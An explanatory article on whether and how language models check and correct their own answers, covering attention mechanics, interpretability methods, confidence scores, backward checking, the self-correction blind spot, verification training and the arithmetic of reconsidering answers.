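# Self-verification in language models: whether and when models check their own answers, and what their attention does meanwhile

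## What does it mean for a language model to check its own answer?

Self-verification is a language model's assessment of whether an answer or step it produced is correct. Chatbots often do this in the text they show the user, where they work out a result, write that they will check it, and go over it again. They may do this at the user's request or unprompted. Some researchers study whether these written checks are accurate and whether they improve the answer. Others look inside the model for the parts that compare an answer with what the question requires.

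In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle called CountDown. In one example, the model had to combine 20, 14 and 40 to make 28, using each number at most once. It wrote five attempts and put a short verdict in brackets after each.

| Attempt | Result the model wrote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
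| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | this works |

The model then gave the fifth combination as its final answer. In these lines it produces answers (it works out a sum), judges them (it adds the remark in brackets) and revises them (it drops one combination and tries another). A model can do one of these correctly and another incorrectly. In the first attempt, it wrote that 40 − 14 − 20 is −10, when it is 6, but its verdict was still right, because neither number is 28. In the bracketed remark, the model compares the written result with the target, but it never redoes the subtraction.

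Researchers distinguish self-verification, in which a model judges its own answer, from self-correction, in which it changes an answer after reconsidering it. They separate the two because a model could reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one. Self-correction is intrinsic when the model has no outside feedback, such as from a calculator or a person who knows the answer.

### Writing one token at a time

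A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. The software that runs the model picks one, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write in this form:

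P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A model that writes like this cannot erase. After writing −10, it can comment on the number or move on, but the number stays in the text and can affect later tokens. No separate system judges the answer. After the opening bracket, the model gives one probability to "this" and another to "not", using the same kind of computation that produced the sum. Lee and colleagues examine the model's internal state just before it writes one of these words.

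A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. Users first got models to write this text by prompting, and an instruction to think step by step was often enough. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a correct answer, or else by training it on another model's chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, combines the two methods. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how R1's forerunner, R1-Zero, learned only from rewards for accuracy and format. For R1, DeepSeek added training on written examples, including about 600,000 that demonstrate reasoning. The company also distilled R1, using it to train smaller models. According to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models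 via Steering Vectors* (2025), these have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), compared with 671 billion for R1.

### Kinds of checking

Checking is prompted when someone requests it, as when a user types "Are you sure?" after an answer or an experimenter inserts "Wait" into the chain of thought. It is spontaneous when the model begins without any such request. The verdicts in the example above are spontaneous, since the model was asked to show its work but not to check it. A check counts as spontaneous regardless of where the habit comes from. DeepSeek filtered some of R1's training examples and had human annotators correct them, and Marjanović and colleagues caution that the model's human-like patterns may owe a good deal to that selection.

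Two of the R1 traces that Marjanović and colleagues reproduce show a further difference, between rechecking a result and changing strategy. In one, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. R1 reaches 3 bolts, writes "Wait", rereads the phrase "half that much" and adds 2 and 1 again. This is a recheck because it tests an existing result. In the other trace, eight people sit at a round table and three of them want to sit together. R1 treats the three as a single block and gets 720 arrangements, which is correct. It then changes strategy, starting again by fixing one person's seat, and gets 240. Reflection is any text in which a model re-examines its own reasoning, so it includes both cases. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) draws the same distinction and uses "rethink" for a change of strategy.

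The line between rechecking an answer and trying a new approach is not sharp, because comparing a second method's result with the first also tests the first. *Self-Verification Dilemma* uses another language model, GPT-5, to classify passages and allows it to mark a passage as unclassifiable. The labelling guide in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) distinguishes more finely. It counts only the step that tests a result as verification, and it counts a switch to another approach after a failed test as backtracking. A step that merely derives an earlier conclusion again is labelled "other". R1's second addition of 2 and 1 would probably count as a recheck in *Self-Verification Dilemma* but might not count as verification in *Apriel-Reasoner*. Different papers can therefore report different counts of checking for the same text.

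Checks also differ in their outcome. A candidate answer is an answer that appears in the chain of thought before the final one, and *First Try Matters* (2025) classifies reflections by how the answer changes from one candidate to the next. A confirmatory check leaves the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. A corrective check replaces a wrong answer with a right one. Some changes fit neither term. R1 replaces a right answer with a wrong one when it goes from 720 to 240, and one wrong answer with another when it later arrives at 480.

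### How attention carries information between tokens

To write "this" or "not" correctly, the model in the first example has to bring together two numbers that stand far apart: the result it has just written and the target in the prompt. In a transformer, the usual architecture of current language models, attention provides the connection. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and defined attention as

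softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are vectors (lists of numbers). The query belongs to the token that collects information, and the keys and values belong to the tokens it can collect from. To score a query against a key, the model multiplies them entry by entry and adds the products. QKᵀ stands for all these scores. Vectors with more entries tend to give larger scores, so the model divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key. Softmax then turns each query's scores into attention weights that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The model multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. The language models discussed here also mask later tokens, so a token can collect information only from itself and earlier tokens.

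Suppose a text has three tokens, "goal", "28" and an opening bracket. Using made-up numbers, let d be 4 and the bracket's query be (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Score | Score / √4 | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |
| 28 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| opening bracket | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The bracket's output is 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.090 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.58). Two thirds of the bracket's attention goes to "28", which contributes most of the first number in the output.

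An attention head is a component that performs this calculation with its own learned queries, keys and values. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and a model stacks many layers. Vaswani and colleagues used stacks of six layers with eight heads in each; the small model that solved the puzzle has 576 heads in total. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, the vector that represents it. The heads add their outputs to the hidden state, then a feed-forward block computes another output from the sum and adds that too. (In many recent models this block is a gated linear unit, in which one set of numbers scales another.) After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

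A feed-forward block processes each token separately, so in this design only attention can move information between tokens. Lee and colleagues therefore expected attention heads to matter in their puzzle, since the prompt states the target. However, a head could only bring the target to the bracket, and a later feed-forward block could do the comparison.

### Observing a model and intervening on it

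Researchers can simply record attention weights and hidden states while a model runs. Four further methods recur in work on self-verification.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that the model may not use it.

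Ablation switches off a component, for instance by setting a head's output to zero. Researchers then test what the model can no longer do.

Activation patching copies internal values from a model's run on one prompt into its run on a slightly different prompt. If the second run's output shifts towards the first's, the copied values carried some of the information that differs between the prompts.

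Steering adds a direction to the model's hidden states, or scales one, while the model writes. If the model then accepts an answer it would otherwise have rejected, the direction can influence its verdicts.

Attention weights are tempting evidence because they are easy to display, as a map of which words a head attends to. The formula itself shows why such a map can mislead. Change the value of "28" in the table from (1, 0) to (0.01, 0) and leave everything else alone. The attention weight is still 0.665, but the output falls to about (0.10, 0.58), and almost none of it now comes from "28". *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) made this objection to studies that rely on weights alone. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add that direction matters as well as size, since values that point in opposite directions cancel. They measure a token's contribution as

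attention weight × (length of value / length of output) × cosine of the angle between value and output

By this measure, "28" now contributes 0.2 per cent of the output and "goal" 82 per cent. The problem occurs in practice. Cunningham and Cirone show that some heads in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, give much of their attention to the first token of a text but take very little from it.

Even a token's true contribution to one head's output does not show what caused the next word, because later layers may cancel or ignore that output. From the second layer on, the hidden state at "28" also contains information from earlier tokens, so attention to that position is not purely attention to the number. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's output by rearranging them. One classifier gave a film review a score of 0.01,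 strongly negative, with high attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed a very different set of weights that favoured other words, including "was", and the score stayed the same. Their main results concern recurrent networks, an older design, and may not hold for transformers, but their reasoning still applies. If the attention could have gone elsewhere with the same result, the original weights do not explain that result.

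An intervention directly tests what causes the model's verdict. Suppose the model has just written 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 and an opening bracket in two runs with different targets. The correct next word is "not" in the run with target 28 and "this" in the run with target 34. A head might attend equally strongly to the target in both runs, so its attention map would look the same. The test is to copy the head's output from the run with target 34 into the run with target 28. If the model switches from "not" to "this", the head's output carried enough information to change the verdict, because it was the only thing changed in that run.

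Interventions can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish patches that restore a behaviour, which show that a component is sufficient, from patches that break it, which show that a component is necessary. If either of two heads can deliver the target, disabling only one changes nothing, and a researcher could wrongly dismiss both. If the model needs two components together, restoring only one also changes nothing, so *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, is too quick to infer from an unchanged output that the relevant information lay elsewhere. Ferrando and colleagues warn that ablating a component by setting its output to zero may push the model into a state that it never enters in ordinary use, so that the disturbance itself causes the failure. A patching result also holds only for the kind of prompts that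 the researchers tried. An intervention is still stronger evidence than an attention map, because it could have failed to change the output.

### Why these studies use open-weight models

All of these methods require access to the model's parameters, also called its weights. These are different from attention weights, which the model computes anew for each text. A company that keeps its model's weights private usually lets outsiders only send in text and receive text back, and some companies also withhold part of the model's output. Marjanović and colleagues note that OpenAI did not release the reasoning chains of o1, its first reasoning model, while Google made those of Gemini 2.5 visible but kept the weights private. DeepSeek published both the reasoning chains and the weights of R1, but not the training data.

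A large model can be hard to study even when its weights are public. Marjanović and colleagues used R1 through a commercial service and analysed what it wrote. Researchers who want to record or change internal values mostly use smaller related models. Lee and colleagues used a model with 3 billion parameters and a distilled version of R1 with 14 billion, and *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* uses distilled versions with 8 and 14 billion. For now, only the companies that hold the weights of the largest closed models can test whether the same mechanisms exist in them.

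## Can a model tell whether its own answer is right?

To test whether a model can judge its own answer, a researcher can show it the question and the answer and ask whether the answer is correct. The probability of the reply is more informative than the reply alone, because a model may write "True" with a probability of 0.99 or 0.51. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) called the probability of "True" P(True) and found that models could sometimes judge their own answers usefully. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) examines when this score is worth a second run of the model, since the probability that a model gives to the answer itself is already a sign of its confidence.

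### Computing P(True)

Before softmax turns them into probabilities, a model's raw scores for the next token are called logits. A vocabulary often holds several versions of a word, such as "True" with and without a space in front. Phalod therefore pools the versions:

ℓ_True = log(sum of e^logit over all versions of "True")

The same sum for "False" gives ℓ_False, and the score is

c = σ(ℓ_True − ℓ_False), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

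Suppose the two versions of "True" have logits of 3 and 2, and the two versions of "False" have logits of 2 and 1. Then ℓ_True = log(e³ + e²) = 3.31 and ℓ_False = log(e² + e¹) = 2.31. The difference is 1, so c = σ(1) = 0.73. This means that "True" gets 73 per cent of the probability the model gives to the two words together. The score ignores every other word, even if the model was more likely to begin its reply with "The".

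Phalod tested five open-weight models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge contains hard science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite a common misconception. For each option, the software averaged the log probabilities that the model gave to the option's tokens, then took the option with the highest average as the model's answer. A new prompt presented that answer and asked for "True" or "False". The models could not write out a chain of thought at either stage.

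The first stage also provides two measures of confidence without running the model again, the average just described and the sum before division. P(True) has to beat both to justify the second run. Phalod compares them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A measure no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

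| Questions | Model | Average likelihood | Summed likelihood | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 |
| | Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| | R1 distilled, 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
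| | Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| | R1 distilled, 8B | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On the science questions, P(True) beats both likelihoods for three of the five models, and by a wide margin for the larger Qwen model. On TruthfulQA, the summed likelihood beats P(True) for all five. TinyLlama's score of 0.363 means that it tends to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The wording of the question also matters more on TruthfulQA. When Phalod presented the task as an audit, the smaller Qwen model's score rose from 0.548 to 0.620.

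Phalod suggests that a model can notice when its reasoning is shaky but not when a fluent statement it has absorbed is false. This is only an interpretation, because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. The distilled R1 model's low scores need similar care. It chose the right option on only 28 per cent of the science questions, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. The model was trained to reason at length before answering but had no chance to do so here, so its results provide little evidence of how well it judges answers it has reached by reasoning.

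A developer could use such a score to decide which questions a model should leave unanswered. If Qwen2.5-7B answers only the half of the science questions with the highest P(True), 12.1 per cent of its answers are wrong. The figure is 14.8 per cent with the summed likelihood and 36.2 per cent with the average. On TruthfulQA the summed likelihood does better than P(True), with 25.7 per cent of answers wrong against 35.1. These comparisons are slightly uneven, because the sum and the average sometimes select different options and Phalod scores the sum on the options it selects. Part of the summed likelihood's advantage may come from selecting better answers.

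A P(True) score of 0.73 does not mean that the answer has a 73 per cent chance of being right. When Qwen2.5-7B's P(True) scores on the science questions were sorted into ten bands, they differed from the actual share of right answers by 0.24 on average. The average likelihood differed by 0.17, although it was far worse at ranking answers by correctness.

### Working backwards from the answer

P(True) gives the model no room to write out its working. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, instead had the model do a calculation whose result they could compare with the question. Suppose Jackie has 10 apples and Adam has 8, the question is how many more Jackie has, and the model has produced two candidate answers, 18 and 2. The method then works as follows.

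1. The model turns each candidate into a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam".
2. The software adds the statement to the problem and replaces one of the original numbers with X.
3. The model works out X.
4. The software compares X with the number it had hidden.

With 10 hidden and 18 as the candidate, X comes out as 26, which does not match. With 2 as the candidate, X comes out as 10, which does. Weng and colleagues hid each number in turn and repeated the whole procedure ten times, so that a candidate's score is

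score = Σ (over 10 repetitions) Σ (over hidden numbers) [1 if the model recovers the number, otherwise 0]

They hid every number because some numbers have no bearing on the answer. If the question is what Dana earned at the weekend, you can't work out from the answer how many hours she worked on Friday. For problems without numbers, they instead asked whether all the statements were true together, which worked less well than hiding numbers when they tried it on arithmetic.

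The strongest model Weng and colleagues tested was code-davinci-002, a closed model from OpenAI. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, backward checking of five candidates raised its accuracy from 60.8 to 65.1 per cent. For the 601 problems whose candidates included both a right answer and at least one wrong one, the check picked the right answer 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with 35.7 per cent for a random choice. An older model, code-davinci-001, gained almost nothing (from 13.8 to 13.9 per cent), which is not surprising, since it has to solve an equation to check an answer and it could seldom solve the original problem.

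Self-consistency, a much simpler method, did better. It samples many solutions and takes the most common answer without checking any of them, and it raised code-davinci-002 to 78.0 per cent on the same problems. Adding backward checking to this vote raised the score by only another 0.3 points. Self-verification methods therefore need to be compared with a vote as well as with a single attempt. Backward checking can also miss errors that come from misreading the question, because the model may well misread it in the same way when it works backwards.

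### Taking many verdicts instead of one

If a single verdict is unreliable, a researcher can average many. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) did this in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a closed Google model from 2024. The model wrote 200 solutions to each problem and judged each solution up to 50 times. Each time, it first rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then checked that version for mistakes. The researchers selected the solution with the highest share of favourable verdicts. When the leading solutions had similar scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

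| Problems | One attempt | Most common of 200 | Best verdicts of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Here checking does beat voting. One example is a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Only one of 200 solutions reached the right answer, 601, while 124 answered 1, so a vote would choose 1. Checking gave the 601 solution a score of 0.98 and the solutions that answered 1 a score of 0.36. More samples would not have helped the vote, because they only make the most probable answer more likely to win.

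Zhao and colleagues also measured how often the model's verdicts were wrong. On problems from MATH, after 20 verdicts on each solution, the model rejected 14 per cent of right solutions and accepted 17 per cent of wrong ones. On a small set of AIME problems, both error rates were 7 per cent, rising to 11 and 12 per cent respectively without the rewriting step. On problems with at least one right solution, the choice became more accurate as the list of candidates grew, although the researchers had expected a longer list to make it harder. Their explanation is that right solutions vary in how carefully they are written, and a longer list is more likely to contain a careful one that the model can recognise as right.

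Averaging verdicts removes errors only if they are random. If each verdict is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 51 verdicts is right about 93 per cent of the time. But if a solution contains a mistake that the model usually misses, so that each verdict is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 7 per cent of the time, and adding more verdicts lowers that further. Judging 200 solutions to a single problem 50 times each also takes about 130 million tokens, which Zhao and colleagues estimate would cost about $650, or $200 if the model first discards the weakest solutions. Because of the cost, the results in the table come from one run.

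### The gap between solving and judging

Judging an answer should often be easier than finding it. In the CountDown puzzle, a solver may have to search through many combinations, while a judge only has to do one calculation and compare the result with the target. A model has a gap between generating and verifying when it judges solutions less well than its skill at producing them would suggest. Subtracting the accuracy at one task from the accuracy at the other does not measure this gap, because random guessing gives the right verdict half the time when right and wrong solutions are equally common, but it solves hardly any problems.

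Zhao and colleagues tested this gap using solutions by Gemini 1.5 Pro that had caused trouble in their experiments, which they gave to other closed models to check. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o recognised 76.5 per cent of the right solutions as right but only 31.0 per cent of the wrong ones as wrong. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 89.6 and 22.5 per cent. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, accepted all the right solutions and rejected 68.8 per cent of the wrong ones. The solutions were selected because they were hard to judge, so the rates are lower than they would be on ordinary answers, and all these models date from 2024 or soon after. Even so, all three models accepted wrong solutions at a higher rate than they rejected right ones.

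### Its own errors and other people's

The models in that test judged another model's work, so the test does not show whether a model is more lenient with its own. Comparing how often a model catches its own errors and another model's would not settle this, because a model's own errors are likely to be the ones it does not know how to spot. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) avoids this problem by using the same error in two conditions. In the first, the error is in the user's message and the model replies to it. In the second, the software inserts the error into the model's own reply, as though the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. If the model corrects the error only in the first condition, its failure in the second is not due to a lack of knowledge.

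The errors come from three sets. The easiest has 286 trivial slips, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Another has 1,313 GSM8K problems in which GPT-4.1 planted a mistake in the reasoning. The last has 448 harder problems with real mistakes by language models. Tsui counts how often the model reaches the right final answer and defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

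For Llama-3.1-8B on the GSM8K problems, these accuracies were 0.019 and 0.652, so the blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.97. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open-weight, non-reasoning models. It was 52.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, both closed models from Anthropic. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7 per cent of the trivial errors in a user's message, but 42.7 per cent of the same errors in its own reply.

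Adding the single word "Wait" after the error, with no training, removed 89.3 per cent of the blind spot on average.

| Share of right final answers (%) | Trivial slips | GSM8K problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Same, followed by "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

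So the models could recognise most of these errors and, left alone, did not start looking. The test measures that start together with the repair, and not a verdict of right or wrong. It also contains nothing but errors. A model that contradicted every user, or that changed its answer after every "Wait", would do well on it, and the accuracies do not show how often the same word would make a model abandon an answer that was right. (Whether reconsidering helps overall is the subject of the next section.)

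The models did not make the planted errors themselves, so the result does not show that they recognise their own work and judge it leniently. The two conditions also differ in more than the apparent author, since a model that answers a user begins a fresh reply, while a model that has just written "The answer is 3" is at a point where replies usually end. Tsui accepts that the design cannot separate these differences and describes the effect in terms of conversational role rather than authorship. P(True) presents the answer in a new prompt, which is much closer to the user condition, so a good P(True) score does not mean that the model would have caught the error while writing.

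The role has a causal effect inside the model. Tsui took the hidden states at the last token of each error and averaged the difference between the two conditions to get a direction. He then subtracted this direction at layer 13 while Llama-3.1-8B processed errors in its own reply. At three times the natural strength, this raised accuracy on the GSM8K problems from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent, still far below the 65.2 per cent the model reached when the error came from the user. Subtracting a random direction of the same length left accuracy at 1.9 per cent. "Wait" hardly moves the hidden states along this direction in either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, so it must work mainly through some other mechanism.

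Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. The typical example in the usual chatbot training collections contains no "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or similar word, compared with 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from such a collection cut its blind spot by 76 per cent. On the trivial slips, part of that reduction is an artefact, because the model also became worse at correcting users (from about 80 to 68 per cent). Reasoning models have little or no blind spot.

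Tsui collected errors that three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and not corrected, then showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them. Moving a real error into a user's message therefore helps only a little, and the models may lack the knowledge to recognise most of the rest. The 64.5 per cent figure applies to planted errors, so it does not measure the share of its real mistakes that a model could have caught.

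### Training a model to verify

Developers can reward judging directly if it lags behind solving. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three open-weight Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, in two versions. One version was rewarded for each right answer, and the other only for correctly judging whether an answer was right. The second version wrote eight answers to each problem, a program compared them with the known solution, and the model then judged whether a given answer was correct. Chen and colleagues kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each batch, so that always saying "correct" would not be a good strategy, and dropped the problems that the model never solved.

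| Model | Rewarded for | Problems solved (%) | Tokens per solution | Right verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | answers | 20.2 | 1,604 | 46.0 |
| | verdicts | 21.7 | 1,227 | 62.3 |
| 3B | answers | 28.5 | 3,273 | 55.2 |
| | verdicts | 29.5 | 1,936 | 65.7 |
| 7B | answers | 38.9 | 4,458 | 68.8 |
| | verdicts | 38.4 | 1,152 | 69.5 |

The last column shows how well the models judged solutions by another model, a distilled R1. Before training, the three models judged 45.6, 59.8 and 64.5 per cent of these correctly. Training to solve problems did not change the smallest model's accuracy at judging and lowered the 3B model's, which fits Chen and colleagues' claim that better solving does not bring better judging. However, the 7B model's accuracy at judging rose by 4.4 points after training to solve problems and by 5.0 after training to judge solutions, so the gap between solving and judging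 may depend partly on model size.

The column for problems solved is more surprising, because models that were never rewarded for solving problems solved about as many as models trained to do so. This is less striking for the smallest model, which neither kind of training helped much. With a vote over its samples, it solved 52.2 per cent of the MATH problems before training, 54.2 after training in solving and 55.2 after training in judging. *S²R* (2025), which describes another method for training models to verify, reports that existing models tend to check an answer by solving the problem again and comparing results. Rewarding such a model for right verdicts largely rewards it for right solutions, so skill in judging should carry over to solving. To get a different kind of check, *S²R* prompted models to verify without re-solving and used another model to filter out the invalid attempts.

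Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to better judgement, saying that the model checks when something is wrong and skips unnecessary checks. As evidence, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite solutions by Qwen2.5-7B as unfinished solutions with planted mistakes, then had the models continue them. The model trained on verdicts recovered more often than the others. This shows that it catches more errors, but not that its solutions are shorter for that reason. Rewarding answers may instead have taught the other models to write longer solutions.

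Training also made the verdicts useful for choosing among answers. When Chen and colleagues added the untrained 1.5B model's verdicts to a vote, accuracy on the Minerva problems fell from 14.3 to 10.7 per cent. After the model was trained on verdicts, adding them left Minerva accuracy at 16.2 per cent and raised MATH accuracy from 55.2 to 56.4 per cent.

Developers can also reward a model both for solving problems and for judging its own solutions. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) introduced a method called RISE, which trains both skills in the same round and combines their rewards in one update. Chen and colleagues found that alternating between the two skills worked better. Their 7B model solved 40.3 per cent of problems this way, against 38.9 when rewarded only for its answers and 37.2 with a method that mixes the rewards at each step. Their 3B model solved 29.4 per cent with alternation, no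 better than the 29.5 it reached when rewarded only for its verdicts. These results all come from mathematics, where a program can label every answer, and Chen and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

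## Does asking a model to reconsider improve its answer?

Tsui's test with "Wait" did not establish how often models change a right answer to a wrong one when they reconsider. A person who asks a model to review an answer usually doesn't know whether it is right. Researchers imitate this situation by adding a second turn, in which the model sees the question and its finished answer again, gets no new information, and gives a final answer. The model corrects some wrong answers but also changes some right ones to wrong, so accuracy rises only if the corrections outnumber the new errors.

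### The arithmetic of a second look

Suppose a model answers N questions and gets a share a of them right. On review it puts right a share h of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones. It had (1 − a)N wrong answers, so it gains (1 − a)hN right ones. It had aN right answers, so it loses abN. Dividing the difference by N gives

change in accuracy = (1 − a)h − ab

Suppose that, when asked to reconsider, a model corrects a fraction h = 0.20 of its wrong answers and changes a fraction b = 0.06 of its right answers to wrong ones. If half its answers are right at first, accuracy changes by 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.07, a rise of 7 points. If 80 per cent are right at first, accuracy changes by 0.2 × 0.20 − 0.8 × 0.06 = −0.008, a fall of 0.8 points. Both rates are the same in the two cases, but in the second the model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to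 lose. Reconsidering leaves accuracy unchanged when the initial accuracy a is h/(h + b), which is about 0.77 here.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses this formula to compare 29 open-weight models. The results for two of them show how much starting accuracy matters. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
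|---|---|---|
| Right at first (a) | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers put right (h) | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled (b) | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller model changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger model's rate, but still gained 25 points.

In practice h, the share of its errors that a model corrects, may also fall as the model improves, because the errors it still makes are the hard ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model that got 94 per cent of its answers right corrected 16.7 per cent of its errors, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model, which were less accurate, corrected 26.8 and 29.1 per cent. The DeepSeek model's rate is uncertain because it made few errors.

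If one review helps, it is tempting to ask for more. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that if h and b stay the same from round to round, accuracy after t rounds is

aₜ = U − (1 − h − b)ᵗ × (U − a₀), where U = h/(h + b)

U is again the break-even point. With the rates used above, a model that starts at 50 per cent reaches 57 per cent after one round, 62 after two and 71 after five, and approaches 77. A model that starts at 80 per cent falls towards 77. Yang and colleagues call U an upper bound, which is true only for models that start below it. They compared the formula with five rounds of review by three closed and five open-weight models, and the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones.

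### Why early gains did not count

By 2023, researchers had claimed large gains from several published self-correction methods. Huang, Chen and colleagues retested these methods in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then answered again with the feedback in view, for up to two rounds of review. They tested the closed models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, and the open-weight Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters. The questions included CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each.

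| Questions | Model | First answer (%) | One review (%) | Two reviews (%) | With correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| | GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| | GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| | Llama-2 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| | GPT-4 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| | GPT-4-Turbo | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
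| | Llama-2 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Every model lost accuracy on both sets. Except for GPT-3.5, each score comes from 200 questions, so a difference of a point or two is only a few answers. The losses of Llama-2, and of GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, are far larger. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA are often related to the question, so asking a model to find problems with its answer can push it towards one of them.

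The last column follows the earlier methods, in which the software used the known answer to stop the model once it was right. The model therefore never changed a right answer, so b is zero and the change in accuracy, (1 − a)h, cannot be negative. Even blind guessing would look like self-correction under this rule. If the first answer to a question with five options is wrong, two different guesses among the other four will find the right one half the time. That alone would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent on CommonSenseQA, close to the 89.7 it reached. The rule also has little practical use, because a user who already had the correct answers would not need the model.

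Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave eight open-weight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters even more help. Each model saw the right answer to every question it had got wrong, wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, and tried again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, even though the models again retried only wrong answers and so could not lose any right ones. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan conclude that such models are unlikely to correct themselves reliably without the answer. That conclusion goes a little too far, because writing a useful hint is a different task from finding a mistake.

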